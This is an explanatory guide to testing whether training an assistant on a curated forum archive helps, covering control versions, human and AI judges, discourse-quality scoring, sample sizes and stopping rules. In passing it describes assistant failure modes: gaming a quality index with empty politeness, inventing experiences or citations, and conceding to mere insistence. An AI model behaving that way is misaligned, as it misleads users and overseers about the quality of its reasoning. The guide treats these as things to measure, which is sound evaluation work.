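If people like the replies of an assistant trained on an archive, its developer has learned very little about whether the archive helped. People may have liked the assistant just as much before the training, or training on any other posts from the forum may have had the same effect. A useful test must be able to show that the archive added nothing.

### Six versions of one assistant

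The developer can make six versions of the same assistant that differ only in their examples or instructions:

| Version | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing |
| Random | Training on random posts from the forum |
| Up-voted | Training on the forum's highest-scoring posts |
| Chosen | Training on posts from the archive |
| Matched | Training on archive posts with the same mix of lengths and topics as the random posts |
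| Rules | No training, but the forum's rules in its prompt |

The four training sets should have the same number of posts, the same range of dates and the same limit on posts per author. If matching leaves only 1,000 of 2,000 archive posts, the other sets must also be cut to 1,000. The developer must also edit all four sets the same way. If only the archive posts lost their personal anecdotes, the benefits of editing would look like benefits of the curator's taste.

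Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Random and untrained | The forum's general style, plus any damage from fine-tuning itself |
| Up-voted and random | What votes add |
| Chosen and up-voted | What the curator's choice adds to votes |
| Chosen and random | Everything that selection adds, including length and topic |
| Matched and random | What selection adds apart from length and topic |
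| Matched and rules | Whether examples teach more than written instructions |

Suppose people have a conversation with one of the versions and then say whether it made them reconsider anything. These invented results would be bad news for the archive:

| Untrained | Random | Up-voted | Chosen | Matched | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 10% | 9% | 16% | 10% | 17% |

The chosen version beat the random version by six points, but the matched version did not beat the random version, so the whole advantage came from length and topic. The developer could get much the same benefit by asking for longer replies. Pasting the rules into the prompt worked at least as well as training. A developer who had tested only the untrained and chosen versions would have seen a two-point improvement and might have released the model.

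Two training runs on the same posts can also produce somewhat different models, so a developer who trains each version only once could mistake a lucky run for a benefit of the archive. The developer should train each version at least three times, drawing a new random sample of posts for each run of the random version.

### Choosing the conversations

Participants should know that they are talking to an AI. The conversations should last several turns, so that the test covers replies to objections as well as opening arguments. It also matters whether participants disagree with what they read.

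*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, some people talked to an AI that helped them examine their own views, some answered similar questions alone, and some watched an unrelated video. Comparing the first two conditions let the researchers separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the questions, much as the rules version separates the effect of examples from the effect of instructions.

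The AI conversations improved the quality of the later discussions by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with the questions alone. The improvement over the video was 0.38 in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy, but only 0.04 in one-sided groups. A developer who tests an assistant on people who already agree with it could therefore miss an improvement.

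### Who should judge

Forum members are the best judges of whether a model has learned the forum's norms. But they may also reward familiar phrases and favourite arguments, so they shouldn't know which version of the model wrote a reply.

**Outsiders** are more like the assistant's eventual users. They are less likely to reward the forum's habits, but they may not notice a false claim about an unfamiliar subject.

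**People on the losing side** hold a view that the reply argues against or that is rare on the forum. They can say whether the reply describes their position as they would. They will probably give lower ratings to any reply that disagrees with them, so the developer should compare their ratings across versions, not with other people's ratings.

**AI judges** can read thousands of replies cheaply, but may prefer whatever resembles an AI model's own writing.

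Vecchi and colleagues asked five moderation experts and a group of crowdworkers about the same comments. The experts hardly agreed with one another, but they wanted a moderator to step in on fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowdworkers wanted it for up to 90%. Crowdworkers reacted most to misinformation, disrespect and inappropriate language, whereas the experts' decisions depended most on how constructive a comment was. Crowdworkers with moderation experience were less likely than the others to flag misinformation, so a developer who relies on experienced moderators may miss false claims.

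The developer should report each group's verdict separately. If forum members prefer the chosen version and outsiders don't, the most likely explanation is that the model learned to sound like the forum, and averaging the two verdicts would hide this.

### Can an AI model judge for the forum?

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested how well models recognize what a community values. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from above the 95th percentile of their subreddit's scores and half from below the 70th. The models had to say which half each comment came from. The table shows how often each would rank a high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one:

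| Model | Comment only | With the comment it answers and a description of the subreddit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 53% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 58% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 65% | 71% |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 74% | not tested |

GPT-4o scored 58%, where guessing would score 50%. Giving it three labelled examples raised its score only to 60%, and asking it to reason step by step lowered it to 56%. With simple prompts, the prompted models missed over 80% of the high-scoring comments.

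Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes to find out why it made them. The model often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort, and it sometimes accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. A preference for visible effort is especially harmful in this test. The chosen version will probably write longer replies than the matched one, and an AI judge could mistake the extra length for better quality and attribute it to the archive.

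The comments date from 2016 and 2017, the labels are votes rather than a curator's choices, and the prompted models are well behind today's. A developer should therefore test a current judge directly on pairs of chosen and unchosen posts, held out of training and matched for length and topic. If the judge picks the chosen post about half the time, its judgments of the trained models don't show whether they learned the curator's taste, though it may still be useful for counting insults or checking citations.

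### Why the rules version is a serious competitor

Examples may not help a model more than a short list of rules would, because the model has to work out the rules from the examples. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer model mostly failed to do this without an editing step. With an editing step, its success depended on the type of norm. Some of the 48 norms were instructions about symbols, length or wording, and others involved made-up words, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore".

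With the editing step, the newcomer followed norms 61% of the time when they needed one small insertion, 32% when they concerned the whole message, such as its length, and 17% when they required an exact count. The rate also depended on which model did the editing. It averaged 69% with Gemma 4 31B, compared with about 35% for two smaller models.

A norm like "concede a point when the evidence is against you" depends on the whole conversation, so it may be harder to infer than a favourite symbol. The study didn't compare inferred norms with stated ones for the same newcomer, but the rules version does, using the norms the developer cares about.

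The model may also copy irrelevant habits, as a newcomer might. To check for this, the developer can list ten harmless habits in the archive before training, such as bolding key phrases or using a common sign-off, and afterwards count how often each version uses them. If the version trained on the chosen posts picks up these habits but doesn't concede points or give reasons more often, it has learned the wrong part of the posts.

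### Measuring the quality of a discussion

The Discourse Quality Index is a well-known alternative to asking people what they like. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, designed it for parliamentary debates, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should reason together. It scores only speeches that say what should or shouldn't be done. Li and colleagues adapted it for online chat by replacing a category about interruptions with one about engagement:

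| Category | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Doesn't respond to others' points | Responds to them |
| Level of justification | No reason | At least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | Interests of a particular group | The common good |
| Respect for groups | Only negative statements | At least one positive statement |
| Respect for others' proposals | Only negative statements | At least one positive statement |
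| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | Restates a position | Proposes common ground on the issue |

The index has no threshold for a good discussion. The political scientists Bächtiger and Lindell suggest using a very good debate as a benchmark instead. In the best parts of a Swiss committee's debate on language policy, 68% of speeches had at least two complete justifications, compared with 39% in a range of parliamentary debates and 10% in discussions among ordinary citizens. But the citizens were disrespectful much less often than the politicians. The developer only needs to compare six versions, so it doesn't need a threshold.

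A bigger problem is that the index has no standard way to combine its categories. Li and colleagues added up the scores, so justification, scored up to 3, can affect the total more than engagement, scored up to 1. The scale for counterarguments is odd for an assistant, since ignoring an opposing argument scores 0 but insulting it scores 1. The developer should therefore look at the categories as well as the total, but differences in single categories are hard to detect. Of the 21 comparisons Li and colleagues made, only one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

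AI models can do the scoring, but their reliability varies by measure. On 89 chat messages, the scores from Li and colleagues' AI judge correlated with human raters' scores at 0.70 for the total and 0.74 for level of justification. The correlation was only 0.05 for respect for groups, probably because most messages got the same score on that measure.

Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, had six AI models score 100 transcripts from Israeli parliamentary committees. Agreement averaged 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but was only 0.08 for level of justification. Agreement was higher, at 0.57 to 0.58, for categories that an AI model devised after reading ten other transcripts. The models scored passages of up to 1,500 words, so the reasoning in a single reply may be easier to judge.

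An assistant can also score well on the index through empty politeness. If it starts every reply with "That's a good point", it gets full marks for respecting counterarguments, even if the point never affects its answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that measures like this "capture how agents talk, not whether they reason together". Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences. Some kinds of dishonesty are easier to observe in an assistant, and the developer should measure them separately.

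### What else to measure

**Invented facts and experiences.** The developer can count each version's claims of personal experience and check a random sample of its factual claims and citations.

The developer should record the average length of replies, then repeat part of the test with every version's replies limited to 150 words. If an advantage disappears under the limit, it probably came from reply length.

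**Even treatment of political sides.** The developer can write prompts in mirrored pairs, such as asking for the strongest case for raising the minimum wage and the strongest case against. Supporters of each side then rate the case for their own view. If the two sides' averages are 5.5 and 4.5 out of 7, the gap is one point. The important comparison is between this gap and the untrained version's, which shows whether training widened it.

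**Willingness to concede.** Half of the test conversations should include a correct objection with new evidence, and the other half only a repeated assertion. A simple score is

score = share conceded to good evidence − share conceded to mere insistence

A model that concedes to evidence 80% of the time and to insistence 10% of the time scores 70 points. A model that concedes to evidence 95% of the time and to insistence 60% of the time scores 35, even though it concedes more often.

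The developer should check that the trained versions still do well at tasks the forum never discusses and don't turn them into debates. These tasks might include fixing a spreadsheet, planning a meal or writing a letter to a landlord.

### How many conversations the test needs

If the true success rates of two versions are p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

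The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The delta rates of the fine-tuned and general models on r/ChangeMyView, 9.0% and 16.8%, are a realistic example:

n = 7.84 × (0.082 + 0.140) / 0.078² ≈ 286

A slightly more exact formula gives 289, so the developer needs about 290 conversations per version, or 1,740 for all six. With 159 per version, the test would detect this difference only about 55% of the time.

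Six versions can be paired in 15 ways, and testing every pair would make a false alarm likely. It is better to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as matched against random, matched against rules, and chosen against up-voted. Dividing the accepted 5% chance of a false alarm among these three raises the number of conversations needed to about 385 per version.

Conversations with the same person also aren't independent. If each participant has m conversations with the same version and their results have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to multiply n by

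1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of conversations per version rises from 290 to about 406. Smaller differences take many more conversations to detect, about 1,000 per version for half the gap (9.0% against 12.9%).

Showing that an archive is useless also takes more data than showing that it has a large benefit. Suppose the matched and random versions each succeed in 12% of 290 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +5 points, so the archive might still have a worthwhile effect. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way takes about 900 conversations per version.

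### Results that should stop a project

The developer should write down the stopping rules before training, since it is easy to explain away a bad result after months of work. The exact thresholds depend on the assistant, but any of these results should be enough:

- **The matched version is no better than the random one**, and the confidence interval rules out a gain worth having, such as three points. The curator's choices then add little beyond length and topic.
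- **The rules version does as well as the matched and chosen ones.** The developer should use the prompt, which is cheaper and easier to correct.
- **The untrained version beats the chosen one with outsiders**, even if forum members disagree. The archive may be excellent, but the assistant was already better for its users.
- **People on the losing side recognize their views less often** than they did in the untrained version's replies. Since charity to opponents is a main reason for using the archive, higher ratings from everyone else don't make up for this.
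- **Invented experiences or false citations become more common**, and editing the examples and filtering the replies doesn't bring them back to the untrained version's level.
- **The model gives in more often to mere insistence**, or the gap between political sides grows.
- **Performance falls on ordinary tasks.** Most requests to a general assistant have nothing to do with the forum's subjects, so even a small loss there can outweigh a large gain in debates.
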